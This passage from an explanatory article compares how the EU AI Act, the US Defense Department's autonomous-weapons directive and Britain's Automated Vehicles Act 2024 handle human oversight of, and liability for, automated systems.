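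The oversight duty has not yet taken effect. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, trains or airliners, because the EU regulates them under separate laws. Those laws must take the Act's requirements into account when they are updated. The Act does not cover military systems.

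### Weapons and self-driving cars

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander may exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. Bode and Watts would object that this is too early, since they think control matters most at the moment of use.

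The directive permits considerable machine control and relies on testing and training to make it safe. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions. Operators must have displays they can readily understand and training that explains what the system can and cannot do. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against fast attacks. This exemption covers systems like Patriot and Aegis, a type in which human supervision has already failed.

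The directive goes further than Article 14 by requiring realistic tests of the weapon, and it requires the military to review operators' training periodically. But it sets no minimum for how often operators must catch the machine's mistakes. It is a department policy, not a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat. Once the government has authorised a car as self-driving, that person is immune from prosecution for how it drives while the system is in control. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company that obtained the authorisation, usually the manufacturer or software developer. If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the journey. In 2025 the government said it would implement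 the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

The Act gives control to the machine and assigns liability accordingly. It aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, so it calls for evidence about the car rather than a human supervisor. If the car can signal a person to take over, it must give them enough time to do so and deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. This is more realistic than expecting the person to catch a failure that comes without warning.

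The immunity ends when the time allowed for the takeover runs out. A person who has taken over, or should have, is responsible for what follows, even if he is still working out what is going on. The Act also gives no immunity to drivers using systems that only assist them, as Autopilot did in Key Largo. A manufacturer can therefore leave most of the responsibility with the driver by selling a capable system as mere assistance. The Act makes it an offence to market such a system in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself, but a driver may come to believe this anyway after the car has gone months without a mistake.
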